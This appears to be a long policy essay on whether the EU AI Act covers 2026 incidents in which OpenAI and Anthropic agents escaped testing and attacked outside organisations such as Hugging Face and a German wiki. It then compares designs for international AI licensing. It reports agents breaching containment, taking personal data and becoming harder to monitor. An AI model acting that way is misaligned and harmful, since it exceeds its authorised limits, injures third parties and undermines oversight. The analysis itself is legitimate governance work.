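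OpenAI could reply that it had nothing to report. The Next Web points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Neither the Act nor the Code sets an obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour that causes no damage. This gap is serious because a harmless escape can be an early warning of a harmful one. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI complained that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. The company promised to propose its own framework.

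A duty to report also works only if the company notices the incident. Anthropic's earliest incidents went undetected for about three months, and outsiders found the German one. The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders, in an open letter summarised by Uuk, to build the capacity to check what developers declare about their models. They also wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

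### From conversations to formal questions

On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, its officials were in talks with both companies and had not decided whether to "follow up more formally". MLex noted that the incidents preceded the information requests the Commission sent to more than 30 developers in August, but those requests also covered copyright and general safety practices.

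After the German case, members of the European Parliament called on the AI Office to act urgently and not leave companies to regulate themselves, Euronews (2026) reported. Regnier told journalists that the Commission had seen "many losses of control recently", according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026).

On 9 October, the Act's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on these incidents. The European Commission lists two other subjects for the meeting: how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The experts warned that leading developers had inadequate security and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. The Panel does not appear to have issued a formal alert.

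Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the report that Bot Mutiny relays, revealed on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Office was talking to both companies regularly but had apparently concluded that informal contact was not enough.

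The date of these requests is uncertain. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a speech in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, described questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Those subjects match the August letters. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources, who date the requests to October and say the questions covered the breaches and any organisations affected in the EU. The two companies most likely received separate, more specific letters in the autumn.

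In November, the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur, which lists these subjects:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

The first question suggests that the Commission did not assume it knew about every incident. The last question concerns one of the main ways to discover future incidents. Developers monitor agents partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and OpenAI used such records to reconstruct what its agents had done. If a model reasons without writing down its steps, staff may see a harmful action only after the agent has taken it, and investigators will have less evidence of why it happened.

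OpenAI says it has since restricted internet access, built more isolated test environments and spent more on monitoring. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, and PYMNTS reports that the company later resumed outside testing with additional safeguards. The AI Office now has to rely mostly on the companies' own descriptions to judge whether these changes are adequate.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Press accounts had been calling this an investigation since October, which is fair in the everyday sense. Legally, the Commission was still gathering information and had not opened proceedings, which would mean that it was considering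 a fine.

### Does the Act cover a model during testing?

Article 3(63) of the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model or system reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore "very clearly" does not apply to these activities. He thinks lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

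A Commission official, whom Euronews did not name, took a different view, saying that the Commission will not enforce the Act during the testing phase but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission favours a broad reading that would let the AI Office police development in some circumstances, and compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

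The comparison is more convincing as a reason to change the law than as an interpretation of it. Under the Act, making a model available on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply its research model to Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's staff could not use the model and did not want it there.

Article 2(8) also says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could cite this, since an agent attacking a real company has left the simulation. But the Act defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, which describes a planned trial, whereas the attacks were accidents.

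The exclusion helps a company much less when it tests a model it has already released, because the test happens after the model has reached the market. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported that one of OpenAI's two models was not yet public, which implies that the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. The Commission could therefore build a case on Sol's part in the attack without relying on the virus comparison. That case would be narrower than the headlines suggest, because the unreleased model did most of the damage.

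Anthropic's three models differ in their release status. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, but has said only that the earliest incidents date to April, so the attack may have come before or after the release. It offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations but sold its restricted version, Fable 5, to the public. If the two versions legally count as one model, releasing Fable 5 would have placed that model on the market. Scannell's argument is strongest for the third model, because it was for internal research.

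Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release or use. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Most of the incidents occurred during adversarial testing, which Article 55 also requires, and it would be odd if that requirement allowed providers to test recklessly.

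However, Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Article 3(63) excludes unreleased models from that category. The two provisions are consistent if the duty covers the development of a model that the company eventually releases. On this reading, the AI Office can ask what went wrong during development once the model is on the market, but not if the model is never released. Article 52 complicates this reading because it requires providers to notify the Commission of certain models before release. Lawmakers evidently wanted some supervision to begin before release, though a duty to notify is much lighter than a duty to prevent harm.

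In its 2025 guidelines for model providers, the Commission treats everything a developer builds from the same large initial training run as one model, both before and after release. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a model already on sale, the Commission could say that the two are one model and that the exclusion had ended. OpenAI has said only that the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission could settle this by asking whether the two models came from the same run. However, the guidelines are the Commission's own interpretation, and a court could reject them.

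Signatories of the safety chapter of the Code of Practice recognise that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. The risks they must consider include loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted this voluntarily, so they can hardly claim that the Commission's expectations surprised them. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, and may use the Code as a measure of good practice. But the Code cannot extend the Act, so the Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking a promise in the Code about a model that the Act does not cover.

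If a company releases a model after an incident, the exclusion ends. By then the company must have assessed the model's risks, and it could hardly leave out an attack the model had already carried out. The AI Office could also test the model. This is probably the least controversial way for the Office to deal with an incident during development, but it comes late. OpenAI's research model had attacked Hugging Face before anyone had to decide whether to release it, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the model.

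A further difficulty is that the attacks took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The providers' duties already applied, but EU law generally forbids authorities from imposing a penalty that did not exist when the conduct occurred. The Commission would have a stronger case against failings that continued after 2 August, such as inadequate safeguards in later tests, a late report about the German wiki or a misleading answer to its questions.

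Scannell is probably right about models that their developers never place on the market, and the Commission has a reasonable case about models already on sale. Only the Court of Justice can settle the disputed cases in between, and it can do so only if the Commission takes a decision and a company challenges it.

### Models that stay inside the company

The answer matters more if developers keep their strongest models to themselves, because a model can cause harm without being released. OpenAI says that in May and June 2026 it began training several research models it did not intend to release, and that one of them was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. One of the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents was also for internal research.

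Under the narrow reading of the Act, if a developer decides a model is too dangerous to release, Article 55 does not apply to that model. The developer would have to give the AI Office a risk assessment for a weaker public model, but not for the stronger one that its own agents use every day.

The Commission could argue against this result, because it treats a model as placed on the market if its internal use is essential to a service for others. That interpretation might cover an unreleased model that a developer relied on to run or maintain its public chatbot. Using the model to design a successor is a harder case, because customers receive only the successor.

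Recital 97 of the Act also supports the Commission's case. It says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that copies personal data from an outside company's systems does affect people's rights. The recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out, but it suggests that lawmakers did not mean to exempt every model that stays on its developer's servers.

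Lawmakers could remove the doubt by applying some duties from the start of a large training run, or from when a company first uses a model internally. They would need to define that moment carefully, because the exclusion exists to protect small research groups, which also train experimental models. The 10^25 threshold would already exempt nearly all of these groups.

### What national authorities could do

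Market surveillance authorities had almost no role, because the AI Office supervises models and most of the systems that developers build on their own models. Other national authorities enforce laws that apply whether or not a company has released its model.

Data protection authorities can act if the agents took personal data. Under the GDPR, an organisation that suffers a breach must normally notify its authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Anthropic told its victims on 27 July, and those it reached had not known until then, so an EU victim could not have notified its authority earlier. An authority could also ask whether the AI developer handled the data unlawfully, but it would first have to decide whether the developer was responsible for processing it had neither planned nor wanted.

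National cybersecurity agencies can help victims, warn other organisations and collect evidence. Under the EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS 2 Directive, many larger organisations in important sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. This duty applies to the organisation under attack, not the company whose agents attacked it, and is unlikely to cover a small programming wiki.

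Criminal law is hard to apply to accidents. EU rules require member states to punish intentional unauthorised access to computer systems, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone intended the attack or, in countries such as Germany, knowingly accepted that it might happen. That was hard to show for the first incidents, but it could become easier if a test has already led to an attack and the company repeats it without improving its safeguards. In California, a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under the state's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

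No data protection, cybersecurity or criminal authority in the EU appears to have publicly opened a case against either company over the incidents by early December 2026. In Germany, where the effect on an EU website was clearest, investigators would need OpenAI's records to establish which model the agents used and who knew what the agents were doing.

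## What a global division of AI licensing could take from the European one

Under one proposal for governing AI worldwide, an international body would license, or at least supervise, the most capable models, and each state would police their use on its own territory. The EU already divides the work in roughly this way, although its AI Office supervises models but does not license them.

Hardly anyone seems to have argued for or against copying the EU's division. People who hold up the AI Act as an example usually mean its rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, praised the Act as a strong regulatory basis for dealing with AI bots. It also summarises a New York Times article that called the Act a cautionary tale, pointing to the delayed high-risk rules and the lack of staff and money. Those complaints are about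 how the EU has carried out its law, and they would apply to any understaffed arrangement, however it divided the work.

Among academic proposals, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued for an international AI organisation with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce them. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) would leave enforcement against companies mainly to national or EU legal systems, and involve the international level only when a state is suspected of failing. It puts the EU on the same level as a state, which is how a developer in California sees it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, assesses the AI Act and the nuclear inspection model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on the same six criteria, including subsidiarity, the principle that authority should sit at the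 lowest level at which it can work effectively.

A licensing body could draw lessons from how the EU splits supervision between AI models and their uses, but those lessons are mostly inferences and rest on a short record.

### Models at the centre, uses in the states

The separation between supervising models and supervising their uses is the part most worth copying. The main arguments for it in the EU were that one change to a model reaches products in every country at once and that few people can test the models. Both arguments get stronger with more countries. Most of the world's governments could not staff a team to test frontier models, and most will never have a frontier developer on their territory.

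Countries disagree about uses of AI, such as whether the police may use facial recognition or whether software may refuse someone a loan, and they can keep disagreeing without weakening a common rule for models. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) similarly expect states to keep their own approaches to matters such as privacy while agreeing on minimum standards against threats to public safety.

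The argument for central supervision is stronger than the European evidence for it. After the agent incidents of summer 2026, one office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the AI Act instead of 27. But the AI Office has not yet published a decision about a model, so nobody can say whether central supervision produces better decisions.

The definition of the line also needs to change as the technology does. The Commission has been slow to update its threshold even though it can do so without a new law, and a fixed number in a treaty would be even harder to change. An international body would therefore need the power to change its threshold itself. Governments would lobby for a threshold that spared their own companies, as France and Germany did in the EU.

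### When one company makes the model and the product

In the EU, the AI Office supervises a chatbot if the company that provides it, or another company in the same group, also developed its model. This makes sense because the Office already examines the model, but it would be hard to repeat worldwide. Under the same rule, an international body would supervise ChatGPT in every member state, and few governments, certainly not China's, would give up control of a product that their citizens consult about politics and religion.

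A more realistic division would have the international body supervise only the model and leave every chatbot to the states. It would also avoid the European oddity of nearly identical chatbots with different supervisors. But a developer would then answer to many national authorities about the same product, and some of their orders would conflict. States could reduce the duplication if each had a right to see the international body's test results for the underlying model.

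Sharing results takes work even inside one institution. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so the staff who enforce the Digital Services Act now oversee it alongside the AI Office. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, thinks the main remaining gap is institutional and recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. An international body would have to connect the risk assessments of dozens of governments, some of which distrust each other.

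### Inspectors, judges and secrets

The AI Office needs help from national police and judges for some inspections, and it relies on national authorities to approve the bodies that assess products on its behalf. These arrangements work because EU law obliges member states to cooperate. An international body would need the same help, often from the government with the most to lose, but would have much less power to compel it. If its inspectors found a serious problem at an American laboratory, the US government would have to help them restrict one of the country's most valuable companies. A home government can also obstruct outside authorities, as the US did when its order shut ENISA out of Anthropic's Mythos model.

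Governments would also worry about spying. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* observes that states have generally been cautious about sharing information on technologies that could decide their fate. Trager and colleagues note a belief that countries have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, and they warn that governments might try the same with an AI inspectorate. The Commission's rules on outside testers deal mainly with commercial conflicts of interest, such as recent contracts with a developer or its competitors. An international body would also have to check whether a tester was working for an intelligence service.

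### Requests with a deadline

A national authority in the EU can ask the AI Office to act on a system it suspects of breaking the rules, and the Office must reply within four months. The Act sets no such deadline for models.

An international body should copy the deadline but apply it to requests about models. Suppose a national authority found criminals using a model to run convincing frauds in the country's language. It could prosecute the criminals, but only the international body could make the developer change the model. Without a deadline, a small country's request might wait behind those of larger members. Four months would be too long for an urgent case, so the body would probably also need a faster procedure.

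The EU requires each request to include facts and solid reasons. This rule would matter more internationally, because a government might file a request mainly to cause trouble for a rival country's leading company. The single point of contact would be less worth copying because it may shut out countries that have not named one.

It is too early to tell how well any of this works. The amendment that created the procedure took effect on 27 July 2026, so no reply could have been due before 27 November.

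### What states would keep for themselves

The AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses, and an international agreement would almost certainly make similar exclusions. Trager and colleagues limit their own proposal to civilian AI. They argue that private companies lead the field, that models for civilian regulation already exist and that arms control is slow and often fails. They cite estimates that in 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion.

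Their definition of civilian AI covers everything except what developers build under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. The AI Act's exclusion depends on how someone uses the AI, whereas theirs depends on who controls its development. A private company's model would therefore need a licence even if an army later bought it. But a government could still keep a project out of the system by taking it over. Governments would be more tempted to do this the more strategically important they think frontier AI is.

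The EU's smaller exceptions, for areas such as courts and critical infrastructure, are less useful as a model, because a global division would leave all uses to the states anyway. But the exception for police systems is badly drafted, which shows why a treaty would need careful wording. The EU's Court of Justice can eventually decide what lawmakers meant, but a similar mistake in a treaty could remain in dispute for decades.

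### Countries that are not ready

In June 2026, ten months after the legal deadline, only nine of the EU's 27 member states had appointed both kinds of authority that the Act requires. EU members are mostly wealthy countries with long experience of product regulation. Anyone drafting a global agreement should therefore assume that many states would have no working AI authority for years.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the aim is to prevent disasters caused by the most capable models, a country that fails to inspect hiring tools does little harm to other countries. Gaps in national supervision become dangerous if the international body relies on states to notice misuse, since criminals could operate from countries that don't check for it.

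The Commission's powers over model providers began on time even though many national authorities were not yet in place, but the rules for high-risk systems were delayed, partly because those authorities were late. An international licensing body should, like the Commission, be able to start before all its members are ready.

### Release is too late for a licence

Most of a model provider's duties under the AI Act depend on placing the model on the EU market. A licensing system should avoid this feature above all. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face in July 2026, and whether the Act covers that model is in dispute.

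A licence to release a model cannot prevent an accident during training or testing, or theft of the model before its release. Covering those risks would mean requiring the developer to get permission before starting a large training run, and probably again before letting the model act on its own inside the company.

The Act contains the beginnings of a licensing system, because providers must notify the Commission, usually before training ends, of models that will cross the systemic-risk threshold. Changing the law to turn this notice into a licence application would be fairly easy, but checking that nobody trains a large model without applying would be much harder.

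*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses that a domestic regulator and an international verification body need substantially different things from controls on AI chips. The domestic regulator can order companies on its own territory to hand over their records. A treaty body also has to consider that a government may be helping to hide a training run. Its inspectors might need to count chips, visit data centres and compare electricity use with what the operators reported. The EU's experience offers almost no guidance on this problem, because the AI Office has never had to check whether a member state was concealing a model.

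### What the EU has that an international body would lack

The EU's division of labour rests on powers that international organisations rarely have.

| | European Union | A typical international body |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Regulations bind governments and companies directly | Treaties bind states, which usually have to pass their own laws |
| Court | The Court of Justice interprets the law for all members and hears companies' challenges | States choose whether to accept a court, and companies often cannot use it |
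| Fines | The Commission can fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | None, unless members grant the power |
| States that fail to act | The Commission can sue them, and the court can fine them | Criticism, loss of privileges or sanctions by other members |
| Market access | The Commission can remove a model from a market of about 450 million people | Only the members can close their markets |

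The first row matters a great deal. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that EU regulations, unlike any other instrument of international law, automatically bind private companies as well as governments. The other international texts on AI are much weaker. All 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and eight other states have signed its AI recommendation, and UNESCO's covers 193 countries, but neither is legally binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. By March 2026, the EU and 18 countries had signed it, but none had ratified it.

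The Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or sued a member state under the AI Act so far, but companies and governments know that it could. An international body without such powers could not threaten to do either.

Access to the European market matters most, because nearly all frontier developers are based outside the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese, and Mistral is the main European exception. The Commission has influence over the American and Chinese companies largely because they want European customers.

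This influence can spread well beyond Europe. According to Trager and colleagues, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted the EU's privacy policy to keep access to the European market, and the rules of at least 120 countries show the effect of the GDPR. A similar effect for AI would make a world body less necessary. But while a privacy rule changes the product itself, an AI developer can adjust the model it sells in Europe without changing how it trains the next one, or keep a model such as Mythos off the European market altogether.

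An international body would have one advantage over the EU if the United States and China joined, because its rules would apply where companies train frontier models. The AI Office can inspect an American company's premises in Dublin but not its laboratory in San Francisco. An international body with access to such laboratories might achieve more than the EU even if its powers were weaker. If both countries stayed outside, the new body would have neither the EU's powers nor access to the main developers, and its members would probably do better to coordinate their own market rules with the EU's.

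*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* concluded in 2020 that an organisation with binding authority would suit the task best, but that states would hesitate to delegate decisions to it, at least at first. Nothing the US government did in 2026 suggests that this reluctance has changed.

### The rival design: certify states and let them license companies

Trager and colleagues start from that reluctance. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than license companies. Each country would regulate the developers on its territory, and the organisation would check whether that country's laws met an agreed minimum and were actually enforced. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author, now chairs the AI Act's Scientific Panel.

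The proposal leaves room for different national methods, but it sketches one based on three kinds of licence:

- a licence to develop and deploy a frontier model, for instance one trained with more than 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the Act's systemic-risk threshold;
- a licence for companies that train models above a certain amount of computation, conditional on their security and their past compliance;
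- a licence for large data centres, for instance those with more than 1,000 specialised chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects.

Developers would have to describe the training method, data and hardware to their national regulator before creating a model. The regulator would then have technical means to check that the project ran on that hardware. A company that tried to avoid the first licence would still need a data centre, which could lose its own licence for helping.

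Trade restrictions would give other countries a reason to join. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and they could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. In the stronger version of the plan, a state would have to adopt these restrictions to be certified. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could begin and let trade pressure bring in the rest.

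Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If American regulators find that a country falls short of ICAO standards, they can stop its airlines from flying to the United States. China and the EU have related policies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also takes aviation as a model, along with shipping and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. It describes their approach as more intrusive than standard-setting, because the international bodies involved monitor whether countries adopt good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them.

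### Which European problems certification would solve

Certification would remove the need for foreign inspectors to enter a laboratory, because the home regulator would inspect it under its own law, with its own courts and police. This would reduce the fear of spying, and a government would have less reason to block its own officials than an international team.

Companies that make both a model and a chatbot would also pose less difficulty, since one government could supervise both. Because regulators would receive information before training, the licence would cover even a model that the company never meant to sell. OpenAI's research model, for example, would have needed permission if its training crossed the threshold.

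Weak national authorities would get more help than they do in the EU. A country could ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, while keeping the power to punish them. The AI Act offers no such service, and although a member state can get advice from the Scientific Panel, it must still set up its own authorities. Certification could also measure capacity better than the EU's lists of appointed bodies do. Trager and colleagues cite the FATF, which tests countries against 11 practical outcomes as well as reading their laws. An authority with one part-time official would presumably fail such a test.

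However, certification would bring back the problem critics see in Ireland's role under the GDPR, where one country's approach shapes enforcement for everyone. The United States would license OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China would license DeepSeek, so each government would be judging companies it also regards as national assets.

The international organisation is supposed to correct a lenient government by withdrawing that country's certificate. In aviation, this kind of threat is believable against a small country whose airlines need to land in New York. It is much less believable in AI against the United States, which makes many of the leading models and controls much of the supply of advanced chips. The Commission has been reluctant to sue EU member states over missing AI authorities, and a new organisation would find it far harder to start a trade conflict with its most powerful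 member.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge part of this weakness. They say that the great powers' interests diverge more in AI than in nuclear power or aviation, where all the large states wanted to stop others from getting the bomb or to keep planes from crashing. They also accept that if a few key markets left the strict version, they could set off a chain of exits. To keep the leading states involved, they consider reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Reserved seats might be necessary to get an agreement, but they would give the most influence to the governments that most need checking.

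The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can identify an aircraft's country of registration, but cannot tell from a medicine or a piece of software which model helped design it. The proposal acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods. Restrictions on chips would be easier to apply, but they would work best against countries that cannot make their own.

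The EU might not qualify even under the version with three licences, because the AI Act requires none of them. That would depend on whether the organisation accepted the AI Office's supervision as a close substitute. The organisation would probably also have to treat the EU as a single jurisdiction for models, since national authorities have no enforcement powers over them.

For the most dangerous models, certification looks easier to begin than an international licensing office but harder to enforce against the countries that matter most. A combination might work better than either, with home states issuing the licences and an international team repeating some of their tests. Trager and colleagues propose part of this, since they would let the organisation monitor companies directly when a state asks. The combined system would require that monitoring for the few states with frontier developers.

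### Europe's push for global rules

EU leaders stepped up their calls for international action in September 2026, after the summer's incidents. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the EU would bring AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace frontier AI development, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). A day later, Euronews published an article titled *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). The question was fair, because talks hosted by the EU cannot slow a training run in the United States unless the company or the US government agrees.

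At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, 20 countries including Canada called for stronger oversight of AI in a joint statement, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). The statement was probably the EU-backed initiative led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, although Uuk counts 20 signatories besides those two. Donald Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax".

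The American government preferred an accord with the companies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets AI developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a firmer arrangement in July, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. A US-led standards body would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. It would be modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Such a body would be a national supervisor for companies that operate worldwide, but it could still fit into a certification system as the American regulator whose work the international organisation checks.

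Virkkunen said in October that she was sure the reluctant countries would return to the question fairly soon, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). She also said the Commission had sent requests for information to some Chinese companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese and American governments had both rejected calls to slow down, on competitive and strategic grounds.

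EU leaders debated the benefits and dangers of AI at a summit in Dublin in mid-November (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026). By then the Commission saw a new opening for global rules, because the Democrats had won both chambers of the US Congress. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss such rules, though it would take time, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Virkkunen was pursuing them through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

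Congress has limited power to help with a treaty, because the president negotiates treaties and the Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds majority. Congress could pass a domestic licensing law, though the president could veto it. Such a law would matter more for certification than for a central licensing office, because certification depends on what each country does at home.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

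In late 2026, the most concrete government plan came from Canada. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said a global body for "technology stability" would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, then raised the idea with counterparts from the G7 and G20. Solomon said the body would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

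Carney's model is the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created it after the financial crisis to coordinate national regulators and monitor risks to the world's financial system. The board publishes a list of the banks whose failure could endanger the whole system, and national regulators then make those banks hold more capital. Its recommendations are not legally binding, and it does not inspect banks. A technology board could similarly identify the models that need the strictest supervision and leave their home states to impose it.

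Testing individual models would go beyond what the financial board does. It would make the Canadian proposal similar to the European division, with a central body responsible for models and states responsible for everything else. But Solomon did not specify in his September outline what would happen if a model failed its evaluation. If the board could only publish the result, its influence would depend on whether governments kept failed models off their markets.

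The outline also shares the EU's timing problem. An evaluation before release would come earlier than most of the AI Act's duties, but it would come too late for a model that causes harm during development and would never happen for one that stays inside the company. The board would have had no reason to examine the OpenAI research model before it attacked Hugging Face.

In November, Carney urged governments at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen to coordinate their oversight of AI, a day after he met President Xi Jinping. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that the Canadian account of the meeting recorded an agreement to strengthen cooperation but gave no mechanism or timetable. Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026) reports that Solomon said on 3 December that something had to be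 set up very quickly.

### Checking what developers declare

In their open letter, The Future Society and others asked EU leaders to support the Canadian board and to provide the capacity to check developers' claims, including how much computation a company used and what its safety tests found. According to Uuk's summary, they asked for this capacity because the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

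The two requests belong together because a board that evaluates models needs people who can test them. Virkkunen has said that some models are now so powerful that assessing them is becoming harder. Rost argues that oversight requires a supervisor who can evaluate the system independently, and that this requirement becomes harder to meet as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. Even full access may not produce reliable results if a model detects that it is being tested.

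Checking how much computation a company reports using is easier, at least in principle, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The AI Office can demand records from a provider that sells in the EU, but most of the data centres are abroad, so it would need help from their owners or from the governments of the countries they are in. Europe can train the specialists and develop the tests without waiting for a treaty, and it could later share both with an international board or with countries that have neither.
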